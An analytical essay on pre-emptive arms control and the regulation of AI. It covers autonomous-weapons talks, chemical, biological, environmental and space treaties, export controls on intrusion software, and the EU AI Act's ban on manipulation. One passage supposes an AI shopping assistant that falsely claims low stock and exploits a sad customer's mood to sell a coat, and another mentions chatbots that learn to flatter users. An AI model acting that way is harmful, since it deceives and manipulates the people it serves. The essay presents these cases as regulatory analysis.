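Members of the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At their review conference in December 2021, they failed to agree on a binding rule. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* attributed this mainly to Russia and the United States. The American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text that would clarify existing law. It was unclear how far a restriction should go, because AI has both civilian and military uses. Experts assumed at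 the time that people still made the final decision to attack.

That assumption was already doubtful by 2023, when Ukraine was using drones that could reportedly attack without human oversight. In November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* cited growing reports that armed forces were testing and deploying autonomous weapons. The talks, which began as an attempt to act before use, have gradually shifted to limiting weapons that armies are starting to adopt.

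A group of government experts met in Geneva in September 2026 to finish a draft that could serve as a basis for negotiations. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that most countries supported the draft, but diplomats told her that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The US government wanted something closer to guidelines because it considers the existing law of war sufficient. Russia, India and Turkey took a similar view.

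The Washington Post, relying on documents and three unnamed people, later reported that American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays that report and adds criticisms from Human Rights Watch. The first three changes below come from the Post and the others from Human Rights Watch.

| Change to the draft | What the lost wording could have done |
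|---|---|
| Cut the words "predictable" and "reliable" | Given governments a property to test before using a weapon |
| Cut ethical considerations | Allowed moral objections to weapons that existing law permits |
| Cut human review of targets identified by AI | Put a person's judgement between the software's suggestion and the attack |
| Cut references to design and development | Applied limits before an army had the finished weapon |
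| Cut explainability and traceability | Helped investigators learn why a system chose a target and who was responsible |
| Narrowed international law to the law of war | Kept human rights law and other rules within the draft's scope |

The talks took place in private, and neither government answered The Washington Post's questions, so outsiders can't check who proposed each deletion. But Le Poidevin's account, published during the talks, also describes late American and Russian deletions. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency that relayed the Post's story, adds that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The American and Russian teams each had about ten lawyers, nearly double the number on many other countries' teams.

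The revised text still calls for human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that can't operate within the law of war. With or without a new treaty, armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticised the final report for leaving out some of the group's progress but judged it a good enough basis for negotiations.

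The CCW's next review conference began on 16 November 2026. Campaigners wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol within one year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked it.

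Early on 21 November, the conference reached a compromise that gives government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The instrument could become a binding protocol or remain a set of guidelines. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS, relayed in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

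Supporters of a treaty disagreed about how much they had gained. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) includes a statement from the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, calling the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

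The mandate is a modest gain. After years of discussing what an instrument might contain, governments have agreed to produce one. But they haven't agreed to be bound by it, and they will write it under the same consensus rule that made the September deletions possible.

The United States has treated autonomous weapons differently from blinding lasers largely because they are more useful to it. In 1995, it dropped its opposition to a ban on blinding lasers within months because it could give them up and keep every laser it valued. In 2026, diplomats said that its position on autonomous weapons had hardened over the previous six months. The US military had used an AI chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, according to the Washington Post. Software that helps people choose targets isn't necessarily an autonomous weapon, but its use shows how much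 the military already values speed in targeting. Requiring human review could slow targeting down.

The use of autonomous weapons has not produced the shock that campaigners need, either. This is partly because outsiders often can't tell how much a person was involved in a particular attack, as A News points out. A photograph of a bombed house doesn't show whether an officer or a program chose the target. Investigators of covert persuasion have similar trouble tracing a changed vote to its cause.

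### Whether a failed rule helps the next one

Defenders of early regulation argue that even failed rules are worth making. They think lawmakers build on earlier texts, and that once a weapon has become a subject of law, governments find it hard to return to having no rules. On this view, it is too soon to judge the autonomous-weapons talks only by the lack of a treaty.

The history of bullets supports part of this argument. Delegates in 1899 used the 1868 declaration against Britain, which had trouble answering because it had accepted the same principle. But the 1868 ban succeeded, so it can't show that failed rules are useful. Aerial bombing is a better test because the early rules plainly failed to prevent what their supporters feared.

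Some of the thinking behind those rules survived. France justified its first large air raid on German factories, in 1915, by saying that the factories made poison gas. Lawyers drafted new rules on air warfare in 1923, including a ban on bombing to terrorise civilians. No government adopted them, yet the League of Nations invoked them when it condemned the bombing of towns in Spain and China in the 1930s. In 1963, a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in a case about the atomic bombs. In 1977, states finally agreed on binding rules for air attacks on targets on land, in an addition to the Geneva Conventions.

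This record shows that lawyers and diplomats kept using the early texts, but it is much weaker evidence that those texts caused the 1977 agreement. Governments negotiating in the 1970s knew what bombing had done to cities in the Second World War, and they might have agreed to similar rules without the 1899 conference at The Hague. Even if the early rules did help, the benefit came 78 years later, after the bombing they were supposed to prevent.

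Choosing cases by looking backwards is also a problem, because anyone who starts from a successful treaty can usually find an earlier proposal that resembles it. A fair test would also include early rules that left no successor, and would ask how often later lawmakers made good rules without a predecessor. States have tried to restrict too few weapons before use for such a test. Established limits can also break down, as they have in nuclear arms control, where states have withdrawn from several treaties in recent decades.

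Weak rules can delay stronger ones. The political scientist Giovanni Mantilla has described how governments under pressure sometimes create face-saving institutions that draw attention away from more serious cooperation. A government could use the new CCW mandate this way, by telling its critics that experts are already working on the problem. Some of these compromises gain force later, as the ban on expanding bullets did after Britain's rivals supported it for selfish reasons, but governments can't know in advance which ones will.

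Weaknesses in an early text can also carry over into later ones. The experts who begin work under the new mandate will probably start from the September draft, which refers to human control but omits the words "predictable" and "reliable". Any country that wants to restore those words must persuade every other member, including the two that reportedly removed them. The ICRC still wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, so the experts will have to reopen at least part of that argument before their mandate ends in 2028.

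## Treaties that forbid a purpose and leave the technology free

Governments could ban exploding bullets and blinding lasers because civilians have little use for them. But waterworks, vaccine makers and satellite operators depend on chlorine, bacteria and rockets, so governments couldn't ban those. For such technologies, states have written treaties that forbid certain purposes or places and let peaceful work continue. Lawmakers face a similar problem with persuasive AI, which has uses in health and education.

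### The general-purpose criterion

The 1899 Hague declaration on poison gas covered only gas delivered by projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters instead, which made the attack technically allowable, according to Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*.

A general-purpose criterion avoids this gap by banning a whole class of items except for permitted purposes. The first article of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention contains one. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, protection or other peaceful purposes, according to the text published by NTI, an American security organisation. The article does not list specific agents, so it also covers organisms that nobody had made in 1972.

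*Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that the 1925 Geneva Protocol had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The 1972 convention lets governments object while a weapon is still in a laboratory or warehouse. Its first article doesn't mention use, but members have since agreed that hostile use also violates it.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons in much the same way. Toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose, according to the text published by OPCW, the organisation that carries out the convention. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and policing. The definition also covers munitions specifically designed to release toxic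 chemicals. It applies to the parts "together or separately", so an empty shell built for nerve gas is a chemical weapon.

The requirement about types and quantities matters because inspectors can't see intentions. A government can say a chemical is for making dye, but it then has to explain why it has that chemical in that amount.

Equipment is harder to classify. Switzerland joined the biological convention with a reservation that let it decide for itself which equipment the ban covered. According to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the United States objected that states should not make such decisions alone. It thought the ban covered equipment whose design showed that it could have no other use, or that it was meant to be capable of the forbidden use. Few items would meet either criterion. A fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and its design may not show which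 its owner intends.

### One chemical under the test

Chlorine is a good example because cities need it to treat water and armies have killed with it. A town of 100,000 people who each use 300 litres of water a day would need 60 kilograms of chlorine a day if the waterworks added 2 grams to each cubic metre. Germany released about 150 tonnes at Ypres, enough to supply this town for nearly seven years.

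| Holder | Amount | Stated purpose | Result under the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town waterworks | 1.8 tonnes | Disinfecting a month's water | Lawful |
| Plastics factory | 500 tonnes | Production that matches its orders | Lawful |
| Army unit supplying the same town | 150 tonnes | Disinfecting water | Doubtful, because the amount doesn't fit the purpose |
| Army workshop | 50 kilograms | Filling bombs to gas enemy soldiers | Unlawful |

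Only the smallest amount is clearly unlawful. The convention sets no weight at which chlorine becomes a weapon, and a large store is only evidence that the holder may be lying about its purpose. The unit in the third row might have an innocent explanation, such as a plan to supply other towns, and inspectors could check whether it had the pipes and pumps to do that.

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts tear gas by purpose. Police may use it on rioters, but members promise not to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare", in the text published by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Scharre and Lamberth call this perverse because it gives enemy soldiers more protection than a country's own citizens. But the rule has a practical reason, which is that soldiers attacked with gas may not know which gas it is and may reply with something deadlier. Scharre and Lamberth suggest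 that French experiments with tear gas grenades early in the First World War may have been part of Germany's motive for using gas.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to destroy chemical weapons capability and to encourage peaceful uses of chemistry, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC). Chemical companies can support such a treaty more easily than one that treats their products as weapons.

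### Inspectors for chemistry and none for biology

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists dangerous chemicals in schedules, which determine what companies must declare and where inspectors go. The ban also covers chemicals outside the schedules, so gassing people with chlorine is forbidden even though chlorine isn't listed.

Manufacturers use phosgene, another gas from the First World War, to make plastics, and it is on the convention's list of chemicals that industry makes in large amounts. Member states must declare any plant that produces more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors can visit sites that produce more than 200. A member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, though no government did so in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that a mistaken accusation would embarrass them or invite a demand in return.

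In July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which were also the last that any member had declared. This is a major achievement, because several governments gave up weapons they already had. But inspectors can only confirm the destruction of stockpiles they know about.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over the stockpile it declared. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on Syrian towns. Foreign ships could remove the ingredients for nerve gas, but the country still needed chlorine to treat its water. Scharre and Lamberth argue that Syrian president Bashar al-Assad used gas because his victims couldn't retaliate. Their explanation is plausible, and it suggests that inspections work less well when a government wants to use an ordinary chemical on people who can't respond in kind.

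The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. In 2026, Shaw, Herzog and Potter wrote in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the convention still lacked an effective way to verify compliance.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official documents, yet it broke the ban. In the years after signing, it expanded its weapons programme, using Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to develop medicines and vaccines, as cover. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described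 the programme to British intelligence, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it had existed.

The civilian cover was effective because the convention protects civilian work. A laboratory that grows plague bacteria may be testing a vaccine, and outsiders can't tell without seeing its records and equipment. Biologists can also destroy a culture before a visit and regrow it from a tiny sample.

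Inspections might not have exposed the Soviet programme quickly. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far more access to Iraq than any treaty would give them, yet the Iraqi government hid its biological weapons programme until 1995. Part of the evidence that exposed it was that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, and its hospitals could have used only a small fraction of that. Applying the general-purpose criterion requires this kind of evidence about quantities, but the biological convention gives nobody the power to collect it.

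Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent several years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and defensive research. These worries were reasonable, since an inspector who checks a vaccine company for weapons may also learn how it makes its vaccine.

Lamberth and Scharre include the biological ban among successful pre-emptive rules, but both "successful" and "pre-emptive" seem too generous. Japan had used plague against Chinese civilians in the Second World War, and the United States had built a biological arsenal before renouncing it in 1969. The convention probably helped make such weapons shameful, and most members don't seem to have wanted them. But it failed to stop one of the governments best able to build them, and other governments took years to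 find out.

### A ban on weather as a weapon

In the early 1970s, the US government feared that armies would learn to modify the environment as a method of war. It renounced hostile uses of the environment in 1972, as Scharre and Lamberth recount. American aircraft had already tried a simple version from 1967, seeding clouds over South-East Asia to turn enemy supply routes to mud, though it is unclear how much extra rain fell. A ban on environmental warfare would therefore come after the first attempt but before anyone knew how well such warfare could work.

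The American and Soviet governments submitted identical drafts of the Environmental Modification Convention in August 1975, according to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. The UN General Assembly approved a revised text the following year by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. States began signing the convention in 1977, and it now has 78 members.

The Environmental Modification Convention covers techniques that change the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". According to the ICRC (2026), the ban applies only if the use of a technique has a hostile purpose, causes destruction, damage or injury to another member, and has effects that are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Under Article III, the convention must not hinder peaceful uses, and members are encouraged to share scientific information. Members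 may research the techniques and own the equipment.

Negotiators explained the threshold in a set of "Understandings" that accompany the treaty. "Widespread" means several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" means months or about a season, and "severe" means serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, resources or other assets. Effects need to meet only one of these tests. Jarose (2024), in *A Sleeping Giant?*, contrasts this with the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which requires environmental damage to be widespread, long-term *and* severe. The negotiating records for that addition describe "long-term" as a decade or more.

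For example, a government may seed clouds to water its own wheat. If it uses the same aircraft to flood 400 square kilometres of a neighbour's roads and land, it breaks the convention, provided both countries are members. A flood that covers 30 square kilometres, drains within a week and does no serious harm falls below all three thresholds, even though the government's aim is just as hostile. Some governments tried to remove or clarify the thresholds during the negotiations and at later conferences, but never won consensus.

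States agreed to this ban before the technology was mature, but Jarose also points out that a state violates it only if the damage actually happens. A government that tries to start a flood and fails hasn't broken the treaty, and neither has one that is only preparing to.

The legal scholar Emily Crawford called the convention a "toothless tiger", and many others have thought it covers only far-fetched techniques such as artificial earthquakes and cyclones. Jarose disagrees and traces part of this reputation to a short 1982 commentary by the Polish diplomat Jozef Goldblat. One scholar cited it as his only support in 1989, another cited that scholar in 1993, and a third cited the second in 2004. She thinks these critics mistook the Understandings' list of extreme examples for a definition, even though the list is explicitly incomplete and includes "an upset in the ecological balance of a region",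 which armies can cause with simple methods.

At a 1992 review conference, members agreed that hostile use of herbicides could break the convention, which supports part of Jarose's argument. She would extend this to burning, poisoning and deliberate flooding. Her reading is consistent with the text but isn't settled, because the preamble emphasises new means of warfare and only 32 of the 55 members attended the conference.

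Governments have hardly tried to enforce the convention under either reading. After Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, Argentina called it a clear case of environmental warfare, but Iraq wasn't a member. The destruction of Ukraine's Kakhovka Dam in 2023 affected about 7,300 square kilometres. Russia and Ukraine are both members, and Jarose thinks that if Russia destroyed the dam on purpose, it probably broke the convention. But complaints go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

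Jarose writes that states have rarely raised possible violations, and she implies that none has yet made a formal complaint. Members have reviewed the treaty only twice, in 1984 and 1992. When the UN later asked whether they wanted a third conference, fewer than ten said yes.

There is no known case of a government that wanted to use an environmental weapon and held back because of the convention. Scharre and Lamberth count the convention as a success because armies have not developed these weapons, which they think would undoubtedly have military value. Goldblat doubted that anyone could trigger an earthquake or a cyclone that would hurt only or mainly the enemy. If he was right, generals had little reason to want such a weapon. The American government had also given up environmental warfare before the treaty negotiations began, though the convention may have made it harder to change course.

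The German legal scholar Silja Vöneky is more favourable, arguing in a paper for the *Freiburger Informationspapiere* that the treaty offers at least some protection as long as the United States, China and Russia remain members. This could matter more if scientists learn to alter the climate deliberately, since member governments have already promised not to use such techniques as weapons. There is better evidence that the ban has done little harm to peaceful work so far, as countries still seed clouds for farming and water supplies.

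### Keeping weapons out of orbit

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty controls where states put weapons. Article IV (text published by the US Federal Aviation Administration) forbids members to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the moon or elsewhere in space. Members may use the moon only for peaceful purposes, and may not build military bases, test weapons or hold military manoeuvres there.

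Rockets remain legal under the treaty, including those built to carry nuclear warheads. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* explains that a long-range missile can pass through space on its way to a target without breaking the treaty. Exploration by satellite also remains authorised, according to LegaCarta, a database of international treaties. Spy satellites have operated ever since the treaty took effect, and Article IV does not forbid conventional weapons in orbit. Some analysts think the treaty's many references to peaceful purposes forbid all weapons in space, but states have not agreed on that.

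A ban on missile technology would have had to distinguish rockets for weather satellites from rockets for warheads, although an engineer can convert one into the other. The treaty avoids this problem by forbidding countries to station a weapon in space, whatever rocket launched it. Outsiders can track an object in orbit, though they may not know what is inside it.

The treaty's only measure for checking compliance is a duty to inform the UN and the public about space activities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Outer Space Treaty*. Scharre and Lamberth note that members must also let others visit installations on the moon. That right has been of little use so far, and there is no similar right to look inside a satellite before launch.

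No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since the Outer Space Treaty took effect in 1967. Scharre and Lamberth think bans on weapons in new places succeed when the line is clear and the weapons have little military value. The line was clear in this case, and the weapons had little military value because a warhead in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, while a missile on the ground can be launched at any time. The negotiators also had to satisfy mainly two governments, since few others could reach orbit then.

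The Soviet Union still came close to violating the treaty. From the late 1960s it deployed missiles designed to send a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed one circuit. American officials accepted that this was legal. In 2024, the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The treaty has lasted, but its members depend on their own intelligence services to learn whether another country is about to break it.

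### Export controls on intrusion software

Software is harder to control than chlorine or a satellite because anyone with a copy can make another. The closest attempt at a treaty-like rule for software is part of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which Scharre and Lamberth describe as a non-binding agreement among 42 countries to restrict exports of conventional weapons and dual-use technologies. The members agree on a list of items to control, and each uses its own export laws to decide who gets a licence.

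In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added export controls related to "intrusion software", after journalists and researchers had found that European companies were selling governments tools for spying on dissidents. The definition covers software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and to take or change data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside.

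The drafters controlled the products used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, but not the software itself. They also controlled the "technology" for developing it, which in export law means technical information and assistance. This sensibly focused the controls on sellers. A company that sold the system for operating spyware to a foreign police force would need a licence, but a dissident who crossed a border with spyware on her phone would not be exporting a controlled item.

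Security researchers objected most strongly to the part about technology. A researcher often writes an exploit, code that uses a flaw to break in, to show that the flaw is serious. She then sends it with an explanation to the software's maker, who may be in another country. The explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, although its purpose is to get the flaw fixed. Criminals might find the same flaw and use it while she waited for a licence.

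The objections grew after the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, partly because its engineers in different countries discuss flaws with each other. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year, reportedly because of the legal uncertainty. The department received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and dropped the proposal. The US government went back to the other members to renegotiate the text.

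In December 2017, the members agreed that the technology controls would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The first means telling those responsible for a product about a flaw so they can fix it, and the second means sharing the information needed to deal with an attack. The members also narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and exempted some tools that only install updates.

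These changes made the rule more like a general-purpose criterion. A researcher can send an exploit abroad to get a flaw fixed, while a company may need a licence to send the same information to a spyware developer. But the correction took four years, and researchers could force it only because they understood the rule and powerful companies supported them. Less organised users of a dual-use technology might have failed.

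The controls have had some effect on companies. In 2016, Italy withdrew a broad export licence from Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, though the company could still apply to make individual sales. But licensing only restricts exports if governments are willing to refuse them. Israel isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but bases its controls on the Arrangement's lists, and it approved exports of Pegasus, spyware that several governments have since used against journalists.

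The controls also exempt software that is freely available to the public. This exemption protects open research and is probably unavoidable, since customs officers cannot stop people downloading public code. A similar licensing rule for persuasion software could apply to a company that runs covert campaigns for foreign governments, because investigators can examine its contracts, staff and customers. The rule could do little about a persuasive model whose weights were already public.

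## Laws against hidden influence

Most rules against hidden influence apply to companies rather than governments. The earliest were a response to a cinema experiment that may never have taken place.

### Popcorn and Coca-Cola

A subliminal message is too brief or too faint for people to notice. In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, claimed that such messages could sell snacks. Rogers (1992) describes how Vicary invited 50 reporters to a New York film studio and handed out a press release about a "scientific test" on 45,699 cinema-goers. The release claimed that on alternate nights they had unknowingly seen the messages "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola". Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* gives the claimed sales increases as 57.5% for popcorn and 18.1% for Coca-Cola.

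Vicary never explained how he had controlled the experiment, as First Things' *Eat Popcorn* points out. In January 1958 he flashed the popcorn message to members of Congress, officials and reporters, who could learn little from this because they couldn't tell whether a message was being shown. In a 1962 interview, he admitted that he had collected too little data to be meaningful, according to Discover's *Whatever Happened to Subliminal Advertising*. James Twitchell, who wrote a history of American advertising, thinks Vicary made the results up.

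Later researchers found that subliminal advertisements can work, but only under certain circumstances, according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*. In a 2006 experiment by the Dutch psychologist Johan Karremans and colleagues, flashing the name of an iced tea made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty, which is a much weaker effect than making people buy things they don't want.

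Regulators and industry bodies acted long before this evidence existed. American broadcasters and British advertisers adopted rules against subliminal messages in 1958, and Britain and Australia later added bans to their broadcasting rules. In 1974 the US Federal Communications Commission said that subliminal broadcasts were against the public interest whether or not they worked, because they were meant to deceive. European law has forbidden subliminal techniques in television advertising since 1989. The current rule is Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive. Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, links it to the newer ban on manipulative AI.

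These bans sacrificed little, because advertisers lost only a technique that hardly worked and no doctor or teacher depended on it. Broadcasters could comply by checking whether an advertisement contained hidden frames, without measuring anyone's reaction. Persuasive AI, by contrast, has many honest uses, and an auditor can't find manipulation by slowing down a recording.

There was probably little harm for the bans to prevent. But they established that hiding an influence from an audience can be wrong even if nobody can show that it changed what people bought. They may also have kept lawmakers' attention on flashing images while advertisers found better methods, such as using personal data to choose whom to target. More than 60 years after Vicary's press conference, the first draft of the EU's AI Act still described the problem as subliminal techniques.

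### The five parts of the EU ban

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposed ban on manipulation covered only subliminal techniques that caused physical or psychological harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Parliament sought to add manipulative and deceptive techniques. The final text also covers other kinds of significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

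Article 5(1)(a) forbids companies and public bodies to sell, supply or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- Technique: the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Objective or effect: it aims to distort people's behaviour or does so in practice.
- Material distortion: the change in their behaviour is substantial.
- Impaired decision: people become appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and take one that they would not otherwise have taken.
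- Significant harm: the decision causes significant harm to them, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets each condition. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

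The guidelines' definition of subliminal techniques covers more than flashed messages like Vicary's. It also includes diverting people's attention and altering their sense of time. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or personal weaknesses in a way that undermines free choice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. The Act doesn't require the influence to be hidden, since its preamble includes techniques that people notice but can't resist.

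Nobody has to intend the manipulation either. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or from people's ratings. This could cover a chatbot that has learned to flatter its users. But the Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. A company could argue that almost any unplanned behaviour is incidental. It could also argue that the word "purposefully" requires someone to have a purpose, and the Commission says courts should read the bans narrowly.

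The idea of material distortion comes partly from European consumer law. There, a regulator need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and even accurate information can mislead if the seller presents it in a distorting way. A chatbot that persuades with a selective list of true statements could in principle break the rule, although the regulator would still have to prove the other conditions.

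Significant harm is probably the hardest condition to apply. The Act's preamble mentions important effects on physical health, mental health and finances, and includes harm that builds up over time, but it sets no thresholds. Political influence fits these categories badly, since a voter who changes sides because of a covert chatbot hasn't lost money or become ill. The guidelines do treat forming opinions as part of decision-making, and they name elections as a setting where serious harm is likely. But a regulator would still have to argue that the damage was to other people or to voters as a group, and it is unclear whether a court would accept that.

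Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also applies only where there is significant harm and a material distortion of behaviour. But the regulator doesn't have to show that the system used a particular technique or impaired an informed decision. A system that openly pressed very poor people to take ruinous loans could therefore break this ban without breaking the first.

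The Commission's examples show roughly where it draws the line:

| System or activity | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam | Forbidden | It deceives people and causes serious losses |
| Background sounds make users so anxious that they come to significant harm | Forbidden | It changes their mood in order to change their behaviour |
| Game headset secretly trains a player's brain to reveal bank details | Forbidden | The player is unaware of it and could suffer significant harm |
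| Safe game that players control with brain signals | Allowed | Reading brain signals is not in itself manipulation |
| Chatbot occasionally invents facts | Usually allowed | The errors are incidental, if the company warns users, adds safeguards and avoids sensitive uses |
| Laboratory research on subliminal stimuli | Allowed | The Act doesn't apply to this research |

The headset and the laboratory research show that the Act restricts deployment rather than capability. A company can develop manipulative techniques and test them internally, but it can't sell them in a harmful product. Trials on people outside the laboratory are more restricted because the exemption for pre-market research and development doesn't cover real-world testing.

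### A shopping assistant on a bad evening

Suppose an online clothes shop uses an AI assistant trained to increase sales. A customer tells it she has had an awful week. The assistant has learned that people who write like this buy more if it expresses sympathy, calls the purchase a treat they deserve and says stock is running out. It tells her only two coats are left, although the warehouse has hundreds, and she spends €120 she hadn't planned to spend.

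BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that websites will not be allowed to use AI to trick users into spending money. A regulator would still have to prove each condition of the ban, including significant harm.

The false stock claim is the easiest part to prove, because an investigator can compare the conversation with the warehouse's records. Without that claim, the case is much weaker. Human sales assistants also sympathise with customers and encourage them to treat themselves, and the Act's preamble says that common, lawful advertising practices aren't harmful manipulation in themselves. The difference is that the software responds to signs of sadness because doing so raises sales. The program might not contain anything labelled "low mood", so the regulator might have to send the software pairs of messages that differ only in how unhappy the customer sounds,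 and compare the replies.

Causation is harder to show. Suppose the shop once tested two versions of the assistant, each on 10,000 unhappy customers chosen at random. With the ordinary version, 600 customers bought something, and with the version that responded to mood, 900 did. The mood feature therefore seems to have caused 300 extra purchases, a third of the 900. This is strong evidence about the group, but if nothing else distinguishes the buyers, the chance that the feature changed any particular buyer's decision is only about one in three.

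The article mentions groups as well as individuals, so the group result might be enough for a regulator, but it would be much less useful to a single customer suing the shop. If the shop had never run such a test, the regulator would have to run one or argue from general research. Companies that expect an investigation therefore have some reason not to measure the effect of their own persuasion.

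A court might well find the harm to each customer insignificant. At €120 each, the 300 extra purchases come to €36,000, but each customer lost only €120 and could usually return the coat within 14 days under EU rules on online sales. A customer who made the same purchase every week for a year would spend €6,240, which could be serious for someone on a low income, but the regulator would need records covering the whole year to show it.

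The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities wouldn't help much, since a bad week is not a disability or a social or economic situation. Long-term depression might count as a disability, and heavy debt might count as an economic situation. The shop might still violate the ban even if the assistant has no information about which customers have either problem, because the ban covers effects as well as aims.

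The Act also bans software that infers people's emotions, but only in workplaces and education. A regulator would therefore probably use consumer law against the shop. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices forbids traders from misleading customers about stock, and from knowingly exploiting a misfortune grave enough to impair someone's judgement. It doesn't require significant harm. The AI Act leaves such laws in force, so its ban on manipulation adds most when the harm is severe or no customer is buying anything.

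### Fines and regulators

The largest fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For EU institutions the maximum is €1.5 million, and each EU country decides whether its own public authorities can be fined.

Who enforces the law depends on who made the system and where it runs. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). National authorities supervise most others. The AI Office would handle a complaint about ChatGPT, while a national regulator would handle one about a small shop's assistant built on another company's model.

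In December 2026, fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't appointed such a regulator, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to Politico reporting relayed by UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. It is unclear whether any authority had used the manipulation ban against a company by then. People can complain to the authorities, and the Commission has set up a tool for whistleblowers to report violations. Whistleblower reports may be more useful than complaints against covert influence, because employees can know about a hidden technique that customers haven't noticed.

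### Who falls outside the ban

The requirement of significant harm is the ban's most obvious weakness. A system that slightly changes the views of millions of people may not seriously harm any of them, and most experiments on AI persuasion have measured small changes of this kind. But without the requirement, a company could be fined €35 million for an ordinary sales technique, or a campaign for an effective argument. A law with a lower harm threshold would therefore need to ban a narrower list of techniques.

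Proving a causal link poses a similar problem, although the law eases it somewhat by letting regulators act before anyone is harmed if significant harm is "reasonably likely". They still need evidence of what people would have done without the system, and usually only the company can collect it.

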